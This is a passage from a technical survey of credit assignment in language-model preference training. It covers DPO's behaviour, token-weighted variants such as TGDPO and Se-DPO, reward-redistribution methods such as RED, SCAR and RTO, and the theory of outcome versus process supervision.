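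### Why preferred responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall even when both rewards fall. If the log probability of the preferred response drops by 10 and that of the rejected response drops by 30, the difference grows by 20β. Rafailov and colleagues observed this decline for both responses in their summarization experiment.

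They argue that we should expect DPO to lower the implicit rewards of preferred responses. Averaged over responses that the reference model writes, the implicit reward equals −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the two-choice example, the optimal policy gives AC an implicit reward of 0.64 and each of the other three responses −0.36. The average over the reference model's responses is −0.11, even though the policy has improved. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. Those responses then resemble the reference model's typical output, so their average implicit reward also has to fall. When the team skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

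This explains some decline, but not every decline is harmless. Any probability that both responses lose must go to other responses, and the pair contains no information about those. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this could cause overfitting. The labels add to the danger because most pairs have only one, and the loss −log σ(m) keeps shrinking as m grows, so no finite gap between the two responses minimizes it.

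In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of running DPO until its loss stops falling, using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. DPO's usual settings barely reduced the loss, but they raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 30.6% to 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 21.4% to 30.4% on Arena-Hard. After training to convergence, the win rates were 30.7% and 17.9%, which is almost no gain on AlpacaEval 2 and worse than before DPO on Arena-Hard. The token scores at the lowest loss are therefore not necessarily the best ones.

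### When DPO and RLHF part ways

In May 2026 a further paper questioned whether the two methods share an optimum at all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from a consequence of the formula for the optimal policy:

log(π*(w) / π*(l)) = log(π_ref(w) / π_ref(l)) + (r(w) − r(l)) / β.

Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and the rewards differ by 1. The first term on the right is then −3.0. If β is 1, the sum is −2.0, so even the optimal policy writes the rejected response about seven times as often as the preferred one. If β is 0.1, the sum is +7.0 and the optimal policy favours the preferred response. By the paper's theorem, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy favours the preferred response in every pair. Otherwise, DPO can reduce its loss by raising the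 odds of the preferred response above the reference model's, and still leave the policy more likely to write the rejected one.

The equation does not support such a strong claim. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's own optimum also favours the rejected response in these cases. The derivation of DPO needs only the reward difference, which the equation gives correctly whatever the sign of the left side. With enough accurate labels for a pair, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the ratio that RLHF would choose. The condition identifies the pairs for which neither method changes the model enough to reverse the reference model's preference.

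Training also probably should not always raise the preferred answer's probability above the rejected answer's. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one because it contains more tokens, so a policy may rightly give a thorough preferred answer less probability than a curt rejected one.

The paper also points out that the weight σ(−m) shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 3 log units and β is 0.1, m is 0.3 by the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability. The weight is then 0.43, only slightly below its initial 0.5. But the log probabilities of whole responses can differ by far more. With a starting gap of 50 log units, the weight at the same point would be 0.007, and the policy would almost have stopped learning from that pair.

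The paper proposes Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from m so that such pairs keep a larger weight. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO's win rate was only slightly higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 (25.2% vs. 24.6%), with a larger gain on Arena-Hard (32.6% vs. 28.9%). CPO changes how much each pair counts, but all tokens in a response still share one weight.

### Giving tokens different weights

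Researchers have tried to improve DPO's credit assignment by changing the pairs or the loss, and Jiang and colleagues changed both. They had GPT-4 edit only the undesirable parts of each rejected response, using the original preferred response as a guide. The edited version then served as the preferred response, so the pair resembled AC against AD. Their loss gives extra weight to the tokens that differ, especially those with a low probability under the policy.

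The edited pairs contributed more than the weights. Average accuracy on four question-answering datasets was 61.3% for DPO, 62.5% with the weights alone, 63.4% with the edited pairs alone and 65.1% with both. For a version of Llama 3, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 16.0%, 17.7%, 20.6% and 22.4%, in the same order. Some of this gain comes from new information that GPT-4 added by working out what was wrong with each response.

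*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), or TDPO, uses the same preference pairs as DPO but adds a term to the loss. At each position, it measures the KL divergence between the reference model's and the policy's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then sums these values for each response. It subtracts the preferred response's total from the rejected one's and reduces the margin by a multiple of the difference. According to *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025), this gives better control over alignment and the diversity of the output. But the token scores still count equally, so TDPO limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model without estimating which tokens caused the preference. Zhu and colleagues make the same criticism, that TDPO, like DPO, has no token-level reward to guide it.

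Zhu and colleagues' method, TGDPO, weights tokens by their scores. It first trains an ordinary DPO model to get the scores, then runs training again with each token's term in the loss multiplied by 1 + α × score in the preferred response and by 1 − α × score in the rejected one. With α = 0.5, a false "40" with a score of −0.4 in a rejected summary would get a weight of 1.2, and a harmless word with a score of +0.2 would get 0.9. Training would still lower the harmless word's probability, but less strongly.

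Zhao and colleagues argue that scores from a finished run become outdated because the important tokens change during training. Their method, Se-DPO, appeared in August 2026 and recalculates the weights at every step. A small network computes each token's weight from the size of its current score and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. This design follows from the paper's calculation that, if each score is a true value plus independent noise, the weights that give the least noisy total are proportional to the size of the true value divided by the variance of the noise. Se-DPO scales the weights to average 1 within each response and uses equal weights for the first 4% of training, while the scores are still mostly noise.

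The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference labels from two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM. "Static credit" is a version of Se-DPO that calculates the weights once, after the initial phase, and freezes them. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark, a language model grades each answer separately instead of comparing two.

| Labels | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
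|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Static credit | 42.3% | 31.2% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | TGDPO | 43.9% | 34.3% | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Static credit | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

TGDPO's gains are modest but fairly consistent, and unlike DPO, it kept its gains when trained to convergence. It is less clear whether better credit assignment causes them. Zhu and colleagues took token scores from two DPO models of very different quality, one with β at 0.1 and the other at 0.01, and TGDPO performed almost equally well with both. They see this as robustness, but it could also mean that the accuracy of the scores matters little. By the published formula, with β at 0.01 and α at 0.5, a token whose probability had doubled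 would get a weight of only 1.003.

Se-DPO's gains on the two comparison benchmarks are larger, and the weak results for static credit support the idea that weights should change during training. Language-model judges tend to reward longer answers, and Se-DPO's were longer than DPO's, but it kept a large lead after a correction for length. The drop on MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9 with ArmoRM labels, remains unexplained. The comparison may also be inexact, because the figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published a year earlier, which suggests that nobody retrained those models for the new study.

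Token weights also break a step in DPO's derivation. With a different effective β at each position, the normalising constants no longer cancel between the two responses, and both methods leave them out. Zhu and colleagues proved that the omission doesn't change which policy is better on any one pair, but it can change how much each pair counts relative to the others. Zhao and colleagues call their loss an approximation for this reason. Their weights also depend on the size of the scores whose accuracy is in doubt, so a token that gets a large score by accident can receive more weight in the next update. They checked for this and found almost no correlation between a token's final weight and how much its score fluctuated late in training. That makes it unlikely that the weights amplify noise, but the check would not detect a score that is stable and wrong, such as one that is always too low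 for the token "40".

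## Splitting one score into token-level rewards

DPO produces token scores as a by-product of training. Other methods create token-level rewards deliberately through reward redistribution, which divides the reward model's single score for a response among its tokens before PPO updates the policy. Redistribution requires no new human feedback, so the token rewards can contain only what a model has already learned from the preference labels. For the bridge summary, it would split the score of 1.2 among 120 tokens, ideally giving the "40" a negative share.

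### Rules for dividing the score

The rule that needs the least extra computation uses numbers that the reward model already computes. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each position in a text as a mix of information from other positions, weighted by attention weights. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) take these weights from the reward model's last layer, at the position where it outputs the score. They rescale the weights to add up to 1 over the response and give each token its weight times the score.

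Attention weights are never negative, so no token can get a reward whose sign is opposite to the total's. If the reward model puts a tenth of its attention on the "40" because the figure is wrong, the "40" gets a reward of +0.12, probably more than most of the correct words get. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats good and bad passages alike.

RED allows negative rewards, because each token earns the change it makes to the reward model's score:

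reward of yₜ = R(x, y₁, …, yₜ) − R(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If adding the token "40" lowers the unfinished summary's score from 1.8 to 0.9, that token gets a reward of −0.9. The reward model computes an internal state at every position, so Li and colleagues obtain all the scores in one pass by applying its output layer to each state. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, which is the same for every response.

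*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the score among the parts of a response. Computing these values requires scores for versions of the response with parts missing, so *SCAR* replaces the missing parts with blank spaces and runs the reward model on the result. A response of N parts has 2ᴺ such versions. An approximation called the Owen value reduces the computation by adding or removing neighbouring parts as a group, so that it grows with the square of N. For longer texts, *SCAR* also uses larger parts, such as phrases or sentences instead of tokens. Training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts for 1,000 steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as the parts and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, although each method was run only once.

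Two further methods work with longer passages because a single token often means little. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "ce" and "redd". *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts a new segment wherever the fine-tuned model was very uncertain about the next token, assuming that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of the next phrase. It then trains a new reward model on ordinary preference pairs. This model gives each segment a reward, and the average over the segments replaces the usual score in the Bradley–Terry loss. During PPO, each token gets an equal part of its segment's reward.

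*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with variants and records how the reward model's score for the response changes. A rule from bargaining theory converts these changes into positive shares and discourages giving nearly all of the score to one sentence. A small network, trained alongside the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that people judge claims and sentences, so a method that assigns rewards directly to tokens can amplify errors in the reward model. Because its shares are always positive, S2T-RLHF cannot penalise the sentence with the wrong cost while rewarding the other four.

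### When the best policy stays the same

A split that depends only on the text so far, such as RED's, leaves the best policy unchanged, by the theorem on potential-based shaping.

Attention weights do not meet this condition. The reward model computes the weight on A after reading the whole response, so A can have different weights in AC and AD. Chan and colleagues offer a proof that their method is potential-based shaping, but their potential is the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far. Both factors depend on how the response ends, so the same unfinished text can have several potentials.

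Cao and colleagues also appeal to potential-based shaping, but they do not supply a potential. They prove that the token rewards add up to the original score, so every policy has the same expected total reward as before. This is correct and means that the best policy is unchanged, but it does not guarantee that PPO will move towards that policy.

PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, so if an earlier token's share of the score depends on a later token, PPO leaves out part of the later token's effect. In the two-choice example, this only narrowed C's lead over D, but it can also reverse which of two tokens ranks higher.

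Suppose a model should write positive film reviews and has just written "not". The reward model scores "not bad" as 1 and "not good" as −1. It scores "bad" alone as −2, "good" alone as +2, and "not" alone as 0. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of what it adds to an empty text (−2) and to "not" (+1), which is −0.5. For "good", the average of +2 and −1 is +0.5. PPO would wrongly train the model to write "good" after "not". The rewards still add up to the correct totals, because "not" gets +1.5 in "not bad" and −1.5 in "not good", but PPO does not count that difference when it assigns credit for the second word.

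Keeping part of the score on the last token reduces the problem. Cao and colleagues keep a fifth there in their film-review experiment. Doing the same in this example would change the two credits to −0.2 and +0.2, so PPO would still favor "good". Keeping more than a third would restore the right order.

Another weakness of attention weights is that they multiply a score whose zero point is arbitrary. In the two-choice example, AC scores 1 and AD scores 0. Suppose the reward model puts 20% of its attention on C in the first response and 80% on D in the second. C gets 0.2 and D gets 0, so the better choice gets more reward. Adding 1 to every score changes no preference between responses, but C now gets 20% of 2, or 0.4, and D gets 80% of 1, or 0.8. PPO would then learn to write D. RED avoids this problem because it subtracts one score from another, which cancels the constant.

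These examples show that reversals can happen, but not how common they are. In a film-review task, Chan and colleagues obtained the highest reward when they split the entire score by attention weights and reserved no extra share for the last token.

The segment method raises a different problem because it changes the total reward. Yin and colleagues fit the average segment reward to the labels, but PPO maximises the sum. A response with ten segments worth 0.4 each has a higher average than one with twenty segments worth 0.3 each, but a lower sum (4.0 against 6.0). Before PPO, they subtract the typical reward for a segment's relative position in the response, which limits the bonus for having more segments but does not make the sum and the average agree. They report competitive results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

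### RTO: using DPO scores as rewards for PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method proposed in *DPO Meets PPO*, takes its token rewards from a DPO model. It first runs DPO on the preference pairs and freezes the result. It then returns to the fine-tuned model and trains that with PPO, using the reward

rₜ = β₁ log(π_DPO(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)) − β₂ log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)).

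The first term rewards tokens that DPO made more probable, and the second is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives the score of an explicit reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses. In the main experiment, β₁ was 0.05 and β₂ was 0.01, so the first term was about 0.035 for a token whose probability DPO had doubled.

The experiment started from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives win rates corrected for response length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. The last three rows are variants of RTO.

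| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 13.22% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.40% | 13.2% |
| TDPO | 20.13% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.46% | 14.5% |
| PPO | 19.47% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.00% | 20.3% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to sentence ends | 23.77% | 19.0% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the last token | 21.09% | 13.1% |
| RTO, token rewards used only for shaping | 27.52% | 19.2% |

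RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the two runs differed in several ways. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size. RTO used both the DPO model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, and its critic started as a copy of that reward model. RTO also used a lower learning rate for the policy. A larger explicit reward model therefore can't explain RTO's lead, but the different critic or learning rate might have contributed.

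Comparing RTO with the two variants that move its token rewards shows the effect of granularity most clearly. All three use the same DPO scores and give a response the same total reward, apart from the KL penalty, so they differ in when the reward arrives. Moving the token rewards to sentence ends lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.2 points, and moving them to the last token lowered it by 5.9. On Arena-Hard, most of the drop came between the sentence-end and last-token variants.

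RTO adds the DPO model's implicit reward to the explicit score, so its gains could come from combining two scores of the whole response. The shaping variant removes this possibility by subtracting the sum of the DPO scores from the last token's reward. This leaves the explicit score as the total, and the DPO scores affect only how the reward is spread over the response. Each DPO score depends only on the text so far, so this is true potential-based shaping. The variant did about as well as RTO, which suggests that the placement of the DPO rewards matters more than their total. A run of PPO with only the small reward model, its score on the last token and the same critic would test this directly, but the published benchmark results do not include one.

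A smaller experiment used Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging 100 pairs of summaries for each comparison. RTO won 61% of pairs against DPO and 67% against PPO. However, the PPO baseline was weak, winning only 41% of pairs against the fine-tuned model it started from.

In RTO's results, rewards at sentence ends did worse than rewards on each token, which counts against the claim by Chen and colleagues that a token-level split tends to destabilise training. But the comparison moved rewards that a DPO model had already assigned to tokens. It did not test the stronger part of Chen and colleagues' argument, that a method can estimate a sentence's contribution more reliably than a token's.

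### Why redistribution can help without new labels

Redistribution can help even though it adds no information about what people want. RED would be pointless with a perfect critic, because shaping leaves exact advantages unchanged. Any benefit must therefore depend on errors that arise in real training.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much such errors can matter. RED's total reward equals the original score minus the reward model's score for the prompt. When the researchers added the prompt's score back, spread evenly over the tokens, the average test reward fell from 3.48 to 2.77, even though this didn't change which response was best. Ordinary PPO reached 1.46.

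Redistribution probably helps partly because it gets the score to early tokens sooner. Suppose PPO's setting λ is 0.95 and an untrained critic outputs 0 at every position. If the last token receives the bridge summary's entire score of 1.2, the first token gets a credit of 1.2 × 0.95¹¹⁹, or about 0.003. If each of the 120 tokens receives a reward of 0.01 instead, the first token's credit is about 0.20. The even split gives early tokens a much stronger signal, even though it doesn't show which tokens are good.

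Setting λ to 1 would have the same effect without redistribution, because the first token would then get the full 1.2. RED and RTO were compared with PPO at λ = 0.95. In *Back to Basics*, PPO did better as λ approached 1, so part of their reported gains may come from a poor choice of λ for the baseline. The same doubt applies to the RTO variants that delay the reward, which also used λ = 0.95.

Chan and colleagues tested even splits in a film-review task where they controlled the length of the text. When reviews had 140 to 160 tokens, many ordinary PPO runs collapsed, while an even split stayed stable. They did not search extensively for PPO settings that might have prevented the collapses. Cao and colleagues later reused Chan's code for film reviews and dialogue, but switched to other code for summaries because they had difficulty reproducing the earlier results. The table shows the average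 rewards in both studies. The informed split uses attention weights in Chan's study and Shapley values in Cao's.

| Study | Task | All on last token | Even split | Informed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues | Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues | Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
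| Cao and colleagues | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues | Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The first study averaged rewards during training and the second measured them afterwards, so rewards can be compared only within a row. In the first study, an even split hurt on film reviews and helped on dialogue. The second found the opposite, so the benefit of an even split evidently depends on the details of training. The informed splits beat the even ones in all six rows, which suggests that it also matters which tokens get more of the reward.

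Redistribution can also make the critic's task easier. Chan and colleagues found that attention-based rewards greatly reduced the critic's loss, and concluded that its estimates had improved. Some of this reduction would occur even without better estimates. If the reward is split evenly across tokens, only half of it remains halfway through the response, so even a critic that always predicts the average remaining reward has a quarter of its former squared error at that point.

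A good potential helps the critic more directly. In the two-choice example with β = 1, the DPO scores of A and B are exactly the changes in value under the optimal policy. With these scores as shaping rewards, the remaining value is 0.36 at the start, after A and after B, so the critic has only one number to learn. RTO's DPO model is imperfect and its scores are on a different scale from the explicit reward, so its critic has more than that to learn. The scores still reduce how much it must learn, which may be why a small critic was enough.

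The informed methods also give the policy more of what existing models have learned. A reward model may have learned that responses with wrong figures lose comparisons, but its score of 1.2 for the bridge summary doesn't show that the figure was the problem. Scoring the text before and after the "40" could show this. SCAR does something similar by scoring many altered versions of the response. These methods need no new labels because they run the existing reward model on more inputs.

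The extra scores are useful only if the reward model is reliable on incomplete text. It was trained on comparisons of complete responses, so it may give an unfinished sentence a lower score just because it is unfinished, or score a text full of blanks unpredictably. Li and colleagues asked 20 people whether RED's rewards highlighted the most important words, and the participants judged 97% of the examples reasonable. The study didn't compare RED with other ways of splitting the score, so it is hard to tell how strict the participants were.

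The team also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards. This is a mild test, because random errors average out over many responses. If a reward model always scored a certain kind of opening too low, the error would not average out, and the critic would have to learn to correct it.

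Splitting the score poorly can produce worse results than not splitting it at all. In the same paper's question-answering experiment with LLaMA-7B, the average test reward was 1.46 with ordinary PPO, −0.43 with attention-based rewards and 3.48 with RED. With Llama 3, the averages were 3.97, 2.48 and 5.63, respectively. Li and colleagues suspect that the attention weights did not reflect what the reward model was rewarding.

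## How much data learning from one score requires

A good split of the score can speed up training, but this does not prove that training on an unsplit score must be slow. Several researchers have argued that it must be, whatever algorithm developers use. Some count the responses a learner must try before it finds the best one, others the examples it needs to estimate rewards accurately, and others the bits of information that each response supplies.

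### Searching for the best response

The starkest argument is Proposition 3.2 of *DPO Meets PPO*. It describes a game in which a learner tries to find the response that a language model, π*, assigns the highest probability. On each try, the learner picks a response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens. It then receives either one score for the whole response or a separate score for each token. The whole-response score is the logarithm of the response's probability under π*, and the token scores add up to the same total. The proposition assumes that at least one response has a probability of A^(−ξ) or more, so a small ξ means that π* assigns a high probability to some response. The learner then needs A^H tries with whole-response scores, but at most A^min(ξ+1, H) with token scores.

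The paper illustrates this with A = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1. There are eight possible responses, and the best has a probability of at least 1/2. The table shows an unlucky series of tries, assuming the tokens are 0 and 1 and the best response is 111. Its probabilities fit the paper's example.

| Response tried | Probability after the decisive token | What the token scores rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 after "0" | All four responses that begin with 0 |
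| 100 | 1/8 after "10" | Both responses that begin with 10 |
| 110 | 1/4 after "110" | 110 |
| 111 | 1/2 after "111" | Nothing, because this is the best response |

A text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so an opening with a probability below 1/2 cannot lead to the best response. With token scores, the learner can therefore rule out every response that starts with such an opening, and it needs at most four tries. A whole-response score for 000 shows only that 000 itself is improbable, so in the worst case the learner has to try all eight responses.

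The learner needs all eight scores only if the score of one response reveals nothing about any other. Suppose instead that the token in each position adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other tokens are. If 000 scores 1.0, 100 scores 1.5, 010 scores 0.8 and 001 scores 1.9, then a 1 adds 0.5 in the first position, −0.2 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The best response must be 101, with a score of 2.4, although the learner has never tried it. Four whole-response scores are enough, the same number as with token scores. For responses of 120 tokens, the learner would need 121 scores instead of 2¹²⁰ (about 10³⁶).

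The quality of a text is not a sum over positions, but Theorem 4.2 of the same paper covers a more general case, in which each token's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and only the weights are unknown. The theoretical version of RTO estimates these weights from preferences between whole responses. Given suitable data, the bound on the gap between its policy and the best one halves each time the number of pairs quadruples. The bound also depends on d and on the data, but it does not include A^H. The exponential data requirement in Proposition 3.2 thus comes from assuming that responses have nothing in common. That assumption fails for any reward model that has learned to recognise wrong figures across many news reports.

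Neither count is close to the number of tries real training needs. Suppose the best summary has 120 tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The summary's probability is then about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, and the proposition's limit for token scores is about 5 × 10³¹ tries. Training succeeds with far fewer tries because the policy starts from a model that already writes reasonable text and each update changes the probabilities of many related responses.

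The argument has more force when success is rare and all-or-nothing. If a proof takes 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof once in about a million attempts. With feedback on every step, it could keep each correct step and retry the next, finishing after about 40 tries at single steps. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theory of this contrast, in which policy-gradient training on outcomes alone can be hard, while rewards for each step require much less of the base model and, in certain settings, let the policy learn responses that the base model would never produce. Preference scores, however, are seldom all-or-nothing. A clear summary with a wrong figure usually scores higher than a muddled one with the same mistake, so the policy can improve one quality at a time.

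### Why coverage matters

When responses do have something in common, statistical theory can bound how much data a learner needs. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the whole response. They proved that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data as the number of steps grows, if the data have good coverage.

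Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the observed totals, and then treats these estimates as if they were real step rewards. If N is the number of recorded trajectories (complete sequences of steps) and H is their length, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / N).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C measures coverage. If C stays the same, doubling the length requires at most eight times as much data.

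Errors in the step rewards might cancel in the total, but this need not make the method fail. Suppose a maze has two routes into a room and two routes out. If the estimated totals are right for all four combinations, both routes in must have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. The errors then only move a fixed amount of reward from one side of the room to the other. This is potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change which routes are best.

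The coefficient C compares how often the policy of interest takes an action in a state with how often the data contain that action in that state. It is the largest such ratio:

C is the maximum, over all states s and actions a, of the frequency of (s, a) under the policy divided by the frequency of (s, a) in the data.

For example, suppose a robot collects data by choosing doors at random in a row of 20 rooms, each with two doors leading to the next, and we want to evaluate a policy that always takes the left door. Each left door appears in half of the recorded trips, so C is 2. If the theory required coverage of complete routes, the coefficient would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because only about one random trip in a million takes the left door every time. Jia and colleagues show that outcome supervision needs only the weaker condition, with C = 2.

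This advantage disappears with text, because every prefix is a separate state. If we replace the doors with two possible tokens, the last state and last token of a 20-token response together identify the whole response. Their ratio is therefore π(y | x) divided by the response's frequency in the data, as in trajectory coverage. Since C can never be larger than the trajectory coefficient, the two are equal, and C is again 1,048,576.

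Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO, and point to robotics as a setting where their bound is more useful. Their theorem still holds for language models, but an enormous C weakens the bound. Standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on C, so they weaken too. For text, the result therefore gives no reason to think that whole-response scores are much worse than step rewards, but it also doesn't guarantee that either is practical.

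The KL penalty helps somewhat by limiting how far the best policy can move from the reference model. The best policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities towards high rewards, so no response can become more than exp(reward range/β) times as probable. If the data come from the reference model and the rewards span a range of 3, C is at most about 20 for β = 1, however long the responses are. For β = 0.1, which lets the policy move further, the limit is about 10¹³. In the two-choice example with β = 1, the optimal policy raises the share of AC from 25% to 48%, so C is only 1.9.

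However, covering the best policy may not be enough. The main bounds use the worst coverage of any policy under consideration, because errors where the data are thin can make a bad policy look best. A dataset that compares only AC with BD has no coverage of AD or BC, so C is infinite for any policy that produces them. This is why very different policies could all fit those comparisons perfectly under DPO. Jia and colleagues show that some algorithms need coverage of only the best policy if they are pessimistic, meaning they assume low rewards where the data are thin.

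The guarantees also extend to preference pairs, both for explicit reward models and for DPO. The new error bound includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is 7 for V = 1 and 403 for V = 3, and the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the factor. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable with Bradley–Terry labels. If two rewards differ by 5, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 6, 99.8% of the time. A hundred labels would often fail to distinguish these cases, but measuring the rewards directly would distinguish them immediately.

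### When the learner collects its own data

PPO generates new responses during training, so it does not depend on a fixed dataset in the same way. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case by replacing coverage with coverability, the best coverage that a single, ideally chosen dataset could give every policy under consideration. Its algorithm needs an amount of data proportional to coverability times H³ to learn from outcomes, and a variant that learns from preferences needs the same amount, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of about H of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

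Coverability is 2 for the row of rooms. For 20-token responses, it is 1,048,576 if any policy is allowed, because no dataset can contain every response often. It is much smaller if only policies close to the reference model are allowed.

Chen and colleagues also proved that outcome supervision can be exponentially worse, even with only two steps. In their construction, the learner chooses a direction a in a space of d dimensions and tries to match a hidden direction v. Let ⟨a, v⟩ be their similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average rewards are

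first step: (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + bonus) / 3

second step: (1 − ⟨a, v⟩) / 3

The bonus is positive only if a is almost exactly v. Either step reward shows whether guesses are getting closer to v. When the two rewards are added, the similarity cancels, so the total is 2/3 for every wrong guess and, in the version used for the theorem, 0.78 for the right one. A learner that sees only totals must therefore try the directions more or less one by one, and in 100 dimensions the construction allows about 640 million. With step rewards, the data needed in d dimensions grows only with d².

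The transitions in this example are deterministic, as they are in text, so deterministic transitions alone do not make outcome supervision efficient. The linear rewards in Theorem 4.2 of *DPO Meets PPO* also matter a great deal, since adding one small bonus to a linear reward produced the exponential gap. But the step rewards in this example contain clues that the total lacks, and a method that only redistributes a preference score has no independent source of such clues. The search is hard because nearly all outcomes receive the same reward and one receives slightly more, which would be an odd way for a reward model to rate summaries.

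A smaller example in the same paper is closer to RLHF because the learner fits a reward model first and optimises afterwards. Suppose a response ends in one of two ways, with true total rewards of 0.40 and 0.39. A mistaken reward model gives them 0.38 and 0.39. If the learner has seen only the second ending, the mistaken model fits its data perfectly. The learner then keeps choosing the second ending, so it never sees the first and never corrects the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting rewards and values together and favouring optimistic estimates. A language model that samples its tokens would probably produce the other ending by chance, but this would correct its reward model only if developers collected new labels.

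Polynomial factors can still matter in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), gives the advantage of process supervision as a factor of n/ln n for chains of n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This ratio applies to training a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, so it does not directly describe how fast a policy learns. The ratio also holds only if different models can reason differently and still produce the same answers equally often.

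The thesis's main bounds do not establish the ratio. With T examples, the error is at most d × n × ln(T/n)/T under process supervision and at most d × n × ln(T)/T under outcome supervision, where d measures the complexity of the models. Both bounds contain the factor n, so they differ only in the logarithm. For n = 20 and T = 10,000, the second is only 1.5 times the first. But Guo reports a measured advantage of 4.8 on mathematics problems that average 14.3 steps, for which the formula gives 5.4. That advantage would be worth having if step labels were cheap, and it is consistent with the polynomial limit that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved.

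### How many bits a score supplies

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, counts information without considering the structure of the task. It argues that a policy-gradient method learns only a constant number of bits from each episode (one sampled response with its reward), however long the response is. Supervised training on a demonstration, by contrast, supplies information with every token.

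The argument follows from the form of the REINFORCE update, (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x). The gradient may have billions of entries, but the software can calculate it from the response and the current policy before the score arrives. Only the multiplier, R − b, contains new information about the reward. If it can take B different values, it supplies at most log₂ B bits. Nothing that training does with the multiplier can increase that amount, because processing a message cannot add information about its source (the data-processing inequality).

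PPO's critic doesn't raise this limit. It assigns different credit to different tokens, but its estimates come from earlier scores, so the new response still adds only one score. A good critic makes better use of the same bits. Methods such as RED instead get a score from the reward model after every token, which gives up to 120 scores for the bridge summary rather than one.

Thinking Machines used the argument to predict how few trainable parameters an update needs. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits if each attempt is graded only as right or wrong. LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, has about 3 million trainable parameters at its smallest setting for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That should be more than enough, and LoRA matched training all the weights in the company's reinforcement-learning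 experiments.

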